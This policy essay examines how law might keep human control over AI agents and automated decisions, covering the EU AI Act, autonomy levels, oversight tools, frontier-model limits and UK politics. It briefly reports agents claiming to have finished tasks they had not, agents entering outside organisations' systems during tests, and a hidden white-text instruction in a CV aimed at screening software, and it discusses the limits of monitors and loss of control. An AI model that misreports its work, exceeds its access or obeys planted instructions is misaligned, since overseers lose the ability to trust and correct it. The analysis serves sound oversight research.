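Anthropic argues that the law should not require a person to approve every action an agent takes, and should focus on whether people can monitor agents effectively and intervene. Its data supports the case against requiring approval better than the case for relying on monitoring, because nobody has yet shown how often people who only watch an agent stop it in time. Software is also easier to test than work in law or medicine, so oversight that works for programmers may not work in a hospital.

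### AI agents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has no category for agents. Most agents count as AI systems, but Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that an agent's tier depends on its field of use, not on how it works. Buying towels is not a listed high-risk use, so a hotel chain's agent that buys them is not subject to the human oversight duty, however independently it acts. If the chain used the same software to rank applicants for cleaning jobs, the software would be high-risk even if a manager approved every step.

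A hotel chain that adapted its AI purchasing agent to recruit staff could become the agent's provider, like the employer who repurposes a writing assistant. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that under the 2026 amendment, the original provider must then help the new provider with documents, known faults and technical access. The original provider does not have this duty if it clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use.

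Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act fits agents badly even where it applies. Article 14, the oversight rule for high-risk systems, relies on a person being able to follow what a system is doing and stop it in a safe state. An automatic shutdown works only if somebody has foreseen the events that should trigger it. Reversing an agent's actions requires an earlier safe state to return to, which may not exist after a payment or an email. The Act is also written for risks that belong to a particular product and stay fairly stable, whereas an agent's risks depend on the tools and permissions its user gives it. The companies that make those tools often have no role under the Act.

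Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic about the legal framework, which they think already covers agents in principle. They think providers should start with a full inventory of what their agent does to the outside world, which systems it connects to and whom it affects. But one of their conclusions is stricter than anything in Gardhouse and colleagues' critique. They argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently satisfy the Act if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts from what the provider tested. Such drift can occur when an agent builds up memory between sessions or finds new ways to combine its tools.

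Regulators have started to act on agents after several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. CBS News reported in October that the US Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December. The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

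### Classifying agents by their autonomy

If purpose is a poor guide to how much control people keep, a law could classify agents by their independence. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as how far its designers intend it to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels, each named after the role left to the user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarise the levels, which apply to the hotel chain as follows.

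| User's role | Division of work | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | The manager picks a supplier and asks the agent for prices |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over | The manager negotiates linen contracts while the agent buys soap |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for expertise and preferences | The agent drafts the monthly order and asks which towels guests liked |
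| Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or an action is risky in a specified way | The agent asks before spending more than €500 |
| Observer | The agent makes all the decisions and the user can only monitor | The manager reads a report at the end of the month |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they use to mean an agent's capacity to act on an intention. Agency grows with the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run unsupervised and still be able to do little.

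Under one proposal, an independent body would issue developers "autonomy certificates" describing how their agents behave, which other developers and agents could check. A hotel chain could use one to find out whether a supplier's sales agent will check with a person before agreeing to a large discount.

A certificate describes an agent's design, but users can change how much supervision the agent gets in practice. A manager who approves 97% of requests without reading them is nominally an approver but has little more influence than an observer. Feng and colleagues also count another AI agent as a possible "user". Budgeting software could therefore be the approver for the hotel's purchasing agent, with no person in the chain. A law meant to protect human agency would have to require a human in that role.

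Regulators cannot assign duties by level of autonomy alone. If they did, an unsupervised calculator would be in the highest level, above an agent that sends a hospital's drug orders to a tired pharmacist for approval.

Singapore's framework combines the two measures. The government launched it at the World Economic Forum in January, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May. The framework is guidance and creates no legal duties. IMDA asks organisations to consider an agent's autonomy and its "action-space", meaning what its tools and permissions let it do. They should also consider how sensitive its data is, how much error the task can tolerate and whether anyone can undo its actions. Autonomy is one factor in the risk assessment because a more autonomous agent is less predictable and more likely to make mistakes.

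Dayos, a company in IMDA's framework, sorted its internal IT requests by how severe a mistake could be, whether it could reverse the action, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles password resets and other easy requests, about 60% of the total, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. Dayos has in effect created its own set of decisions reserved for humans, although it plans to reconsider them as safeguards improve.

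US Senator Mark Warner starts from loyalty to the user. On 29 June 2026 he released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes as the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to let people use an agent of their choice. Any agent acting for a user, including the platform's own, would have to:

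- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations, and not benefit itself at the user's expense;
- keep real-time records of its actions and make them available to the user;
- protect the user's data; and
- obtain express permission, which the user can withdraw, before it passes authority to another agent.

Providers would register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission. Independent bodies could certify the agents, and the provider would then be presumed to comply unless an opponent showed otherwise.

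This is closer to an agency-based law than anything in the AI Act, because the duties come from acting on somebody's behalf, even when the purchase is harmless. But Goodman doubts that the technology is ready. Developers cannot yet produce reliable records of why an agent did something, and an honest mistake about what a user wanted may look the same as a deliberate preference for the platform's own products. The draft also concentrates on consumers. It could protect a guest who uses an assistant to book a room, but it would do little for a small soap maker if the hotel chain's agent stopped ordering from it.

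### What can replace approval of every action

If nobody can review every order, the hotel chain can still set limits in advance, reserve a few decisions for people, and make it possible to find and stop mistakes. How well this works depends on details that a brief legal requirement could easily leave out.

**Permissions and spending limits.** The chain should enforce limits outside the AI model, because, as Nannini and colleagues point out, the model may not follow an instruction such as "do not delete files". An agent that summarises emails should have no technical means of sending or deleting them. Similarly, the purchasing agent's bank card should be set to decline payments above the limit.

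A limit of €500 per order is easy to get around, even by accident, because 100 orders of €499 add up to €49,900. The chain therefore also needs daily limits and limits per supplier. These cap losses but do not ensure that the agent buys well. The 5% overpayment, for example, would fit within any normal budget. In an Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude ran an office vending machine and lost money through transactions it was allowed to make, such as selling metal cubes below cost. A later version at *The Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

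The chain can require a person to approve irreversible purchases, such as non-refundable orders and annual contracts, before the agent makes them. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible. If the same share applied to the purchasing agent's 12,000 daily actions, a manager would have 96 to check each day, which would take almost five hours at three minutes each. The real share could be much higher, because most of Anthropic's sample did not involve shopping. Nannini and colleagues suggest holding back only the actions that depend on the one awaiting approval, so that a disputed carpet contract does not delay milk orders.

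Long tasks also need checks along the way. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, give a formula for how far apart these can be. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, provided the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. To keep that probability above a target *τ*, the longest stretch between checks is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

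If each step is 95% reliable, an agent needs a check every 13 steps to keep at least a 50% chance of making no errors between checks. If each step is 99.9% reliable, it can take 105 steps between checks, even with a stricter target of 90%.

The quality of the checks matters at least as much as their spacing. Li and colleagues give an example of a 100-step task with a check every 13 steps, where each check repairs 99% of the errors that reach it. The chance that at least one check leaves an error in place is then at most 3.8%. If each check caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, that limit would be about 99%. A person approving contracts would probably do better than a tester clicking through commands, but the hotel chain would have to test that.

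A log of every order lets the chain check for harm that builds up across orders. Comparing a month's prices with the market would reveal the 5% overpayment that no single approval could. An auditor also has to compare the log with delivery notes and bank statements, because the log alone is not sufficient evidence. Nannini and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported finishing tasks that the state of the system showed they had not finished. Li and colleagues prove a more general limit. If two situations leave identical records but the agent has departed from its goal in only one of them, a monitor that reads only those records cannot be right about both.

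A hotel chain that uses an AI agent to buy food needs a working way to stop it. Halting the agent does not cancel the 200 orders it placed that morning, and it may leave a hotel without breakfast. The chain also needs a way to cut off the agent's access to payments without the agent's cooperation, a list of open orders, and staff who know how to buy food themselves. It should rehearse the stop as well. If several companies' agents are driving up prices together, stopping one may achieve little, and perhaps nobody has the power to stop them all.

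The head of purchasing could be the person named as responsible for the agent, as long as he or she can change its limits, order it stopped and refuse to use it. Someone without those powers would only be there to take the blame. Naming an employee also prevents the chain from blaming the software. Li and colleagues recall that a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for wrongly promising a passenger a discount. Responsibility is harder to assign when a fault arises between the model's developer, the agent's provider and the maker of a tool, since each may lack information that the others hold.

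These measures mainly preserve the hotel chain's control. They don't help the soap maker that loses half its income overnight unless it can also reach someone who will explain the decision and reconsider it. A law based on human agency would have to add a right to that explanation and review when an AI agent affects people's livelihoods.

### When many reasonable handovers add up

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose most of their influence over the institutions that shape their lives even if every company followed these rules. They worry less about an AI system seizing power than about people handing over one task after another, each time for a good reason.

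On this argument, those institutions serve people partly because of votes and laws, and partly because they need people's cooperation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultural movements need people to take them up. People have bargaining power because they can withhold that cooperation. If AI does most of the work, that power shrinks, and institutions can drift away from what people want without breaking any law.

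Competition makes it hard for companies to stop delegating work to AI agents. A hotel chain that keeps human purchasing staff may lose business to rivals with cheaper agents, so its managers hand over the task even if they would prefer that no hotel chain did. Losing human influence in one area can then make it harder to resist losing it in another. For instance, companies that depend less on workers can spend more on lobbying against rules that would protect those workers.

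One objection is that people can control things without doing the work. Shareholders own companies they could not run, and pensioners vote although governments do not need their labour. If agents reliably follow their owners' instructions, humans could remain in charge of a largely automated economy. Disempowerment is therefore not inevitable, but avoiding it this way depends on people keeping their legal rights after they lose their economic importance. Ownership is also very unequal, so control by shareholders would leave many people with little say.

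AI could also make people more powerful. An assistant can read a 400-page budget for a citizen, or help tenants organise against a landlord. Researchers have no accepted way to measure either these gains or the loss of bargaining power, so they cannot yet tell which is larger. This also makes the theory of disempowerment hard to refute, because its supporters can describe almost any convenient use of AI as a step towards it.

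Anthropic's usage data fits both views. Experienced users give AI agents more control, as the theory predicts, but they also interrupt more, so they have not simply stopped paying attention. The data also comes from software developers who chose their own tool, and they are a poor model for a whole society.

The argument is strongest as a criticism of rules that examine one decision at a time. The hotel chain's choice to automate its purchasing can be informed, reversible and properly supervised, and so can the same choice by ten thousand other companies. Only a rule about the combined effect of these choices could address the problem, such as a requirement that hospitals and power companies keep enough trained staff to work without AI. That would protect the public's collective agency, but it would prevent some organisations from making a choice that is sensible for them.

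### Limits on the most capable systems

Review is hardest inside the companies that build the most capable models, because AI now does a growing share of the research that produces the next ones. If a model designs its successor faster than people can follow, the developers may approve work they don't understand.

EU law covers this only loosely. Developers who follow the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must assess "loss of control" as one of four specified risks. But Gardhouse and colleagues found that the code offers little concrete guidance on how to reduce this risk and does not discuss emergency stops.

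In November 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies proposed limits. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

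On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

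| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Legislation | Agreement between companies |
| What sets off the limit | Risky training, or a much stronger model that would help build the next | A set level of ability relative to people |
| What must happen next | Tests and assessments, a possible government block, or a wait | Proof of adequate safeguards |
| Who can refuse | The government | Unclear without an enforcement body |

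Amodei's plan is based mainly on risk, since the government would act on evidence that training is dangerous. By contrast, the 90-day waiting period would start after a jump in capability and give people time to examine a model before relying on its work. That helps human control only if the evaluators can understand what they find and somebody can extend the wait, since otherwise the company could wait out the 90 days.

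Altman and Brockman justify their plan by human control but use capability as the trigger. Their suggested yardstick, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p*ᵢ to each of the *N* words or word fragments that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. A better predictor has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and companies could use it to compare models if they agreed on the same text and the same way of dividing it.

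On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. That training can make an agent much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text.

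Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure control. Two copies of one model have the same perplexity, though one may run in a sealed test environment while the other has access to a company's bank details and directs a hundred other agents. Feng and colleagues' distinction between ability and autonomy applies here as it does to a shopping assistant. Capability still belongs in the rule, because people find it harder to check work beyond their own abilities, and lawmakers can set a numerical threshold before anything goes wrong.

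A limit based directly on human control would require the developer to show that its staff can detect planted faults in AI-written research, stop a training run, and explain any decision to let one continue. Neither November plan, as published, uses such a demonstration as its trigger. The proposal by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights to ban uncontrollable systems comes closer. Such a test would be harder to write than a perplexity limit, and the companies would have a strong interest in making it easy to pass. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). That charge has some merit against any rule that the largest developers design for themselves, but it is a reason to have independent bodies set and run the tests, not to abandon them.

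## The two approaches applied to the same systems

Risk tiers and agency-based rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same product. Five examples show where they differ: a CV-ranking tool whose results a recruiter signs off, software that closes sellers' accounts on an online marketplace, a companion chatbot, the hotel chain's purchasing agent, and automatic emergency braking in a car.

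Once its postponed duties apply, the EU AI Act would treat them as follows.

| System | What sets off duties | Who has them | Main evidence | What the law misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranking with sign-off | Recruitment is a listed use | Vendor and employer | Technical file, data checks, accuracy tests | Whether the recruiter reads anything |
| Account closure | Nothing specific, as the use is probably unlisted | Marketplace and vendor, for AI literacy only | Almost none | A seller who loses her income overnight |
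| Companion chatbot | It talks to people; harmful manipulation is banned | Mainly the developer | A notice that it is AI | Dependence that causes no provable harm |
| Purchasing agent | Nothing specific | Hotel chain and vendor, for AI literacy only | Almost none | Suppliers who lose their main customer |
| Emergency braking | It is a safety component of a car | Carmaker, under vehicle safety law | Track tests | Who chose between false stops and missed pedestrians |

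For comparison, suppose an agency-based law imposes duties whenever software makes a decision with serious effects on somebody without meaningful human involvement.

| System | What sets off duties | Who has them | Main evidence | What the law misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV ranking with sign-off | The recruiter does not really decide | Employer | Review times, planted errors | Bias spread over thousands of CVs |
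| Account closure | No person decides, and the seller loses income | Marketplace | Reasons, records of any review, appeal results | Buyers whom a dishonest seller cheats |
| Companion chatbot | Nothing, because the user makes the choices | Nobody | None | Manipulation and dependence |
| Purchasing agent | No person decides, and a supplier suffers badly | Hotel chain | Spending limits, logs, a human contact | Small overpayments, price collusion |
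| Emergency braking | No person decides, and lives are at stake | Unclear: driver or carmaker | Proof of human involvement | Whether the brakes work |

The CV tool is the only system for which both laws impose useful duties. The vendor has to test its data, which a recruiter could not do by reading CVs. The employer has to show that its recruiter really makes the decisions, and the vendor cannot know that before the sale.

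The simple agency-based law does not protect the chatbot's users, because no organisation makes a decision about them. Protecting them requires a separate rule on how companies may influence people's choices, like Washington's ban on manipulative techniques but covering adults too. Nothing in either law would reveal that the purchasing agent had overpaid by 5% for a year. This gap is easier to defend, because the hotel chain mainly harms itself.

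### Emergency braking: a case for tiers

Suppose a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The car's stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* is the reaction time and *a* is how hard it brakes. With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, a system that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops after about 16 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels almost 21 metres before touching the brake and hits the child at full speed. If the system had to wait for the driver's approval, it would be no better than the driver.

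A product test suits AI-assisted braking because the task is narrow and a regulator can check the result by driving cars at dummies. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum doubt that uniform performance tests can work for AI in general, but they argue that AI-assisted brakes can reasonably face the same test as any other brakes.

A 2018 crash in Arizona shows that monitoring a self-driving car can be a poor substitute for driving it. A test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before it killed her, but could not classify her. The person employed to take over in such a situation was allegedly watching television on her phone. An attentive driver could probably have stopped in that time, but attention tends to drift when a machine does nearly all the driving.

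People still need a say before the car reaches the road. A more sensitive braking system misses fewer pedestrians but also stops for more shadows, which can cause rear-end collisions. Engineers can measure both kinds of error, but how to balance them is a public decision, which lawmakers can make when they write the test.

### Account closure: a case for agency

Suppose a woman earns most of her income by selling handmade lamps on a marketplace. Software closes her account for fake reviews and freezes €4,000 in payments. A rival bought the reviews to get her banned, but the file contains no evidence of this.

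The AI Act's employment category might cover a courier's account, but a seller is the marketplace's customer, not its worker. The European Commission could not easily add her case to the list of high-risk uses, because new entries have to fit within the eight existing areas. Even if it did, the next person might lose an email account or a payment app that isn't on the list. An agency-based law can cover these cases without listing services, because it applies when the effect is serious and no person considered the case.

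Better software would not solve her problem either. If 99% of the marketplace's 10,000 closures a year were correct, the software would do very well in a product test, but 100 honest sellers would still lose their shops. The lamp seller needs a person who can look at her evidence about the rival.

EU laws other than the AI Act already give her some help. Article 22 of the GDPR may apply, but it protects individuals, so it might not help if she trades through a limited company. The Digital Services Act requires marketplaces to give reasons when they suspend a seller for breaking their terms. All but small platforms must also have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and those decisions may not be solely automated. These duties do not depend on whether the fraud software is high-risk.

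### A model clause

A short clause could build on these rules and on the American laws:

1. **Trigger.** This clause applies when an organisation uses software that materially influences a decision with serious effects on a person or a very small business. The organisation must disclose the software's role and give reasons when it announces the decision.
2. **Human involvement.** A person has made the decision only if, before it took effect, he or she examined the relevant evidence as well as the output, understood the software's known weaknesses, had enough time, and could change the result without penalty. The organisation must prove this.
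3. **Reserved decisions.** Only a person who meets these conditions may convict or sentence someone, take a child from its parents, or refuse medically necessary treatment. Consent does not lift this rule.
4. **Testing.** Every year, the organisation must test the software for errors and for differences between groups. If it relies on human involvement, it must also test its reviewers with planted errors under normal workloads. It must publish how many errors they catch and how many correct results they overturn.
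5. **Remedy.** If no person made the decision, the affected party may have one make it within ten working days. Until then, the organisation must suspend the decision's effects unless that would endanger others or let a likely fraud continue.
6. **Exemptions.** The clause does not apply to minor decisions that are easy to reverse, counting related decisions together. Nor does it apply to safety functions that must act faster than a person can, if they have passed an official performance test.

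The duty to disclose has a broad trigger, like Colorado's, because disclosure requires little of the organisation and people cannot challenge software they don't know about. The right to a new decision is narrower and depends on whether a person really made the original one. An organisation therefore gains nothing by adding a nominal reviewer, since it would still have to disclose the software and prove what the reviewer did.

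A marketplace might try to avoid the rules by keeping a seller's account open but hiding the seller's lamps on page 40 of the search results, delaying payments and raising fees, and calling each step minor. The exemption counts related decisions together to prevent this. A company could also claim that its score was only one factor among many, but a regulator could check this by comparing scores with outcomes, much as the EU Court of Justice did with SCHUFA.

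The conditions for involvement include freedom from penalty for reviewers because the Polish clerks had authority but were afraid to use it. Companies could still evade these conditions by giving reviewers spoken warnings, or by leaving files open to make reviews look longer. Planting errors for reviewers to catch makes evasion harder, provided that the regulator supplies some of the errors.

The clause sets no minimum score for reviewers, because the right balance between kinds of error depends on how much harm each does. A small employer, such as a firm with 20 staff that hires three people a year, can't run a test with 200 planted errors, so its vendor would have to organise one across many customers.

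The list of reserved decisions is short because reserving a decision to people can mean accepting more mistakes. Insurers could evade the rule on treatment by asking for more forms until the patient gives up, without ever issuing a refusal, so regulators would need to treat a long delay as a refusal.

The remedy is the hardest part to get right. If every closed account reopened on request, every fraudster would ask. The exception for likely fraud prevents that, but a marketplace could describe every closure as likely fraud. One compromise is to let the seller keep trading while the marketplace holds her new payments until somebody decides her case. Companies could also make the request form hard to find or assign a reviewer who repeats the software's decision. The clause's conditions apply to that reviewer too, but the seller may need a regulator's help to enforce them.

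The word "minor" is bound to cause disputes, because a €200 loss that merely inconveniences one person could leave another unable to pay the rent, and companies rarely know a person's finances. Regulators could publish a sum below which they presume a loss is minor, and let people show that it was serious for them.

### The cost of reviewing everything

In 1865, the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of self-propelled road vehicles. In *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer, who runs cyber defence for a small island state, fears that human review before every AI decision would waste the technology's speed in the same way. Palmer would rather test systems before launch, monitor them live and use circuit breakers to halt any that misbehave. A different AI model could also check the first model's work.

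Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers refused. But a model that checks another model can have the same blind spots, and neither model can be held accountable for the result.

The time human review takes depends mostly on which decisions the law covers. If the marketplace reviewed all 10,000 closures at 20 minutes each, it would need about 3,300 hours a year, or two full-time jobs. If only 15% of sellers asked for a review, it would need 500 hours. But the marketplace might also make 20 million small decisions a year, such as whether to hide a product review. Checking those at one minute each would take about 333,000 hours, or 200 full-time jobs.

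The objection therefore succeeds against an agency-based law with no threshold of seriousness, but not against one limited to serious effects. Palmer accepts human review for "a small class of decisions that seriously affect an individual".

Timing remains in dispute. The Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of privacy regulators, considers oversight unlikely to be meaningful if people can get help only after a decision has affected them. Palmer prefers quick correction afterwards. That may be enough for a wrongly hidden review, but the lamp seller would miss her Christmas sales if she got her answer in January.

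### Harms that no reviewer can see

Suppose the CV software scores women two points lower than equally qualified men, and individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs this many CVs from each group:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² / 2² ≈ 880

A single employer with two thousand applicants barely has enough data to detect the gap, and a recruiter reading individual files cannot detect it. A vendor with a hundred customers could find it easily by pooling their data. This is a good reason to put the testing duty on the vendor, as the AI Act does. The model clause is weaker on this point because it puts the duty on the organisation that uses the software.

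Coglianese and Crum add that an obvious rule against bias, such as banning developers from using any data on race, can fail. A model could still discriminate through postcodes, and without that data the developers would find it harder to check whether it did.

Security flaws are equally hard to see. An applicant might hide an instruction to the software in white text on a white page, and the recruiter would see only a normal CV with a high score. Other harms fall on people who play no part in the decision. For example, a reviewer might reopen a fraudulent shop out of kindness and have no contact with the buyers it later cheats.

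Supporters of an agency-based law could reply that the public and affected groups should help decide what companies test for and which errors matter most. That would give people more say, but somebody would still have to carry out the tests. The objection therefore succeeds against making human agency the only basis for AI law, but not against including a right to a human decision.

### Is "agency" too vague for a statute?

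Philosophers define agency in different ways, and Liu and Xu consider meaningful human control too imprecise to put directly into legislation. The model clause partly avoids this problem by using neither term. A court would look at what evidence the reviewer examined, how long the review took and whether the reviewer could change the result, all of which leave traces.

The clause still contains loose phrases, such as "serious effects" and "enough time". Risk-based laws have them too. The AI Act, for example, relies on "significant risk" and "appropriate" oversight. Courts have long applied standards like "reasonable care", and regulators can add examples.

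Companies can fairly complain that an agency-based law would make their duties less predictable. The maker of a CV-screening tool can look up its duties under the AI Act before launch. Under an agency-based law, the same tool might create few duties for one customer and many for another, depending on the role each gives its recruiters. This variation is deliberate, because the applicants' positions differ, but it makes compliance harder to plan and to sell as a product feature.

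An employer also exercises agency when it chooses to automate hiring, and a right to human review limits that choice. A legislature cannot settle this conflict with a definition and has to decide whose agency comes first. The model clause favours the person with more to lose from the automated decision.

### Ways to combine them

The AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems, so the requirement does not cover the lamp seller. Muller's risk-first approach has the same weakness if it ranks systems by type.

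Applying both approaches in parallel avoids this. Product duties would depend on the risk tier and fall mainly on developers, while rights to notice and a human decision would depend on the effect on the person, whatever the tier. The carmaker would have to pass its brake test, the marketplace would have to give the seller notice and a human decision, and the CV tool would come under both sets of rules. Companies whose systems come under both would pay more, and lawmakers would have to ensure that these companies don't have to report the same facts twice.

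In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers, proposes something close to this for the UK. It calls for an AI Bill that classifies systems by risk and for a new regulator to enforce it. It also objects that developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, although those organisations are often less able to prevent harm.

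The Joint Committee on Human Rights summarises its main proposals in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). High-risk systems would need approval in advance, and companies throughout the supply chain would have to check for risks to human rights. Organisations would have to disclose any AI that can significantly affect people. The committee also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions, because a human can be present without being meaningfully involved.

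Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, notes that the report gives shopping as an example of low-risk use. If a regulator took that to cover everything a marketplace does, the lamp seller's case would fall in the lowest tier. The disclosure duty could still help her, because it applies when effects are significant. To get a human decision, she would have to rely on data protection law.

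At the top of the scale, the committee would prohibit very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control". The two approaches overlap here, because loss of control is itself one of the harms. The ban would cover developing such systems as well as providing them, which makes proof difficult. Evaluators can test a model for this capacity only once the model exists, so a regulator would have to stop training based on evidence from earlier models or from tests during training. Crick notes that the committee also wants developers to submit powerful models for evaluation and the UK's AI Security Institute to have statutory powers, which would make such tests more practical. The details of the prohibitions would follow a public consultation.

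The committee also wants the Bill to fully implement the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024. Britain has signed it but not ratified it. The convention combines both approaches too. It requires states to respect "human dignity and individual autonomy" and to make sure people have enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed, including those that a person formally took. States must also manage risks according to their severity and probability.

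The treaty sets general aims and leaves most of the detail to each country. A state can either apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or take other measures that serve the treaty's purpose. Ratification would give British campaigners a strong argument for a law, but it would not by itself guarantee the lamp seller a reviewer.

### Rules for how companies manage AI

Coglianese and Crum would regulate AI mainly through companies' own management. A company would have to identify what could go wrong with its system, write procedures to prevent it, monitor the results and keep updating the plan. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the plan and the records. They compare this approach to a leash, which lets a dog move around while someone holds the other end, and contrast it with a fixed guardrail, which suits only a road that nobody expects to change.

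To decide who needs a plan, they first ask whether a human doing a similar task would warrant some kind of risk regulation. If not, regulators might consider the worst that could happen because of the AI. A paid companion needs no licence in most places, but the worst outcome for a chatbot's user could be suicide, so companion apps would probably need a plan under the second test. They would also allow some fixed rules alongside the plan. For example, a chatbot might have to give details of a crisis line when a user asks how to harm themselves.

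They cite studies in which similar rules led to lower toxic air pollution in US states and fewer foodborne illnesses, though they accept that good results are never guaranteed. Pollution and food poisoning are also easier to measure than wrongful account closures. A marketplace that never checks for mistakes could have a well-organized plan and no known errors while still closing accounts wrongly.

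This approach would suit the purchasing agent well, since the hotel chain knows its suppliers and budget better than any regulator. But it gives control to the company's manager or engineer, not to suppliers such as the soap maker or the lamp seller. Lawmakers could extend the plan to suppliers by requiring companies to list every decision with serious effects, name who can change it and report how well reviewers caught planted errors. The people affected would also need a way to reach the person who can change a decision, which no internal plan provides unless the law requires it.

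### The British government's position

The government promised legislation for the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but has not introduced a dedicated AI Bill. Its response to the human rights committee was due on 14 November 2026. Three days later, ten campaigners and experts complained in Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) that no response had appeared. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* also reports that the deadline passed without any commitments.

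Ministers have been more active on security. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament, the minister for AI announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and accepted that the country cannot rely solely on developers to assess their own systems. Soon afterwards, the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The addition would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

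A second parliamentary committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British regulation, under headings that include incident reporting, liability and a power to stop.

The government still wants an international agreement first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to agree common safeguards for increasingly capable systems. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. That is a reasonable point about models that companies build abroad and release worldwide, but it is much weaker for a British employer's recruiters or a marketplace's treatment of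 British sellers, because Parliament can regulate both without waiting for the G20.
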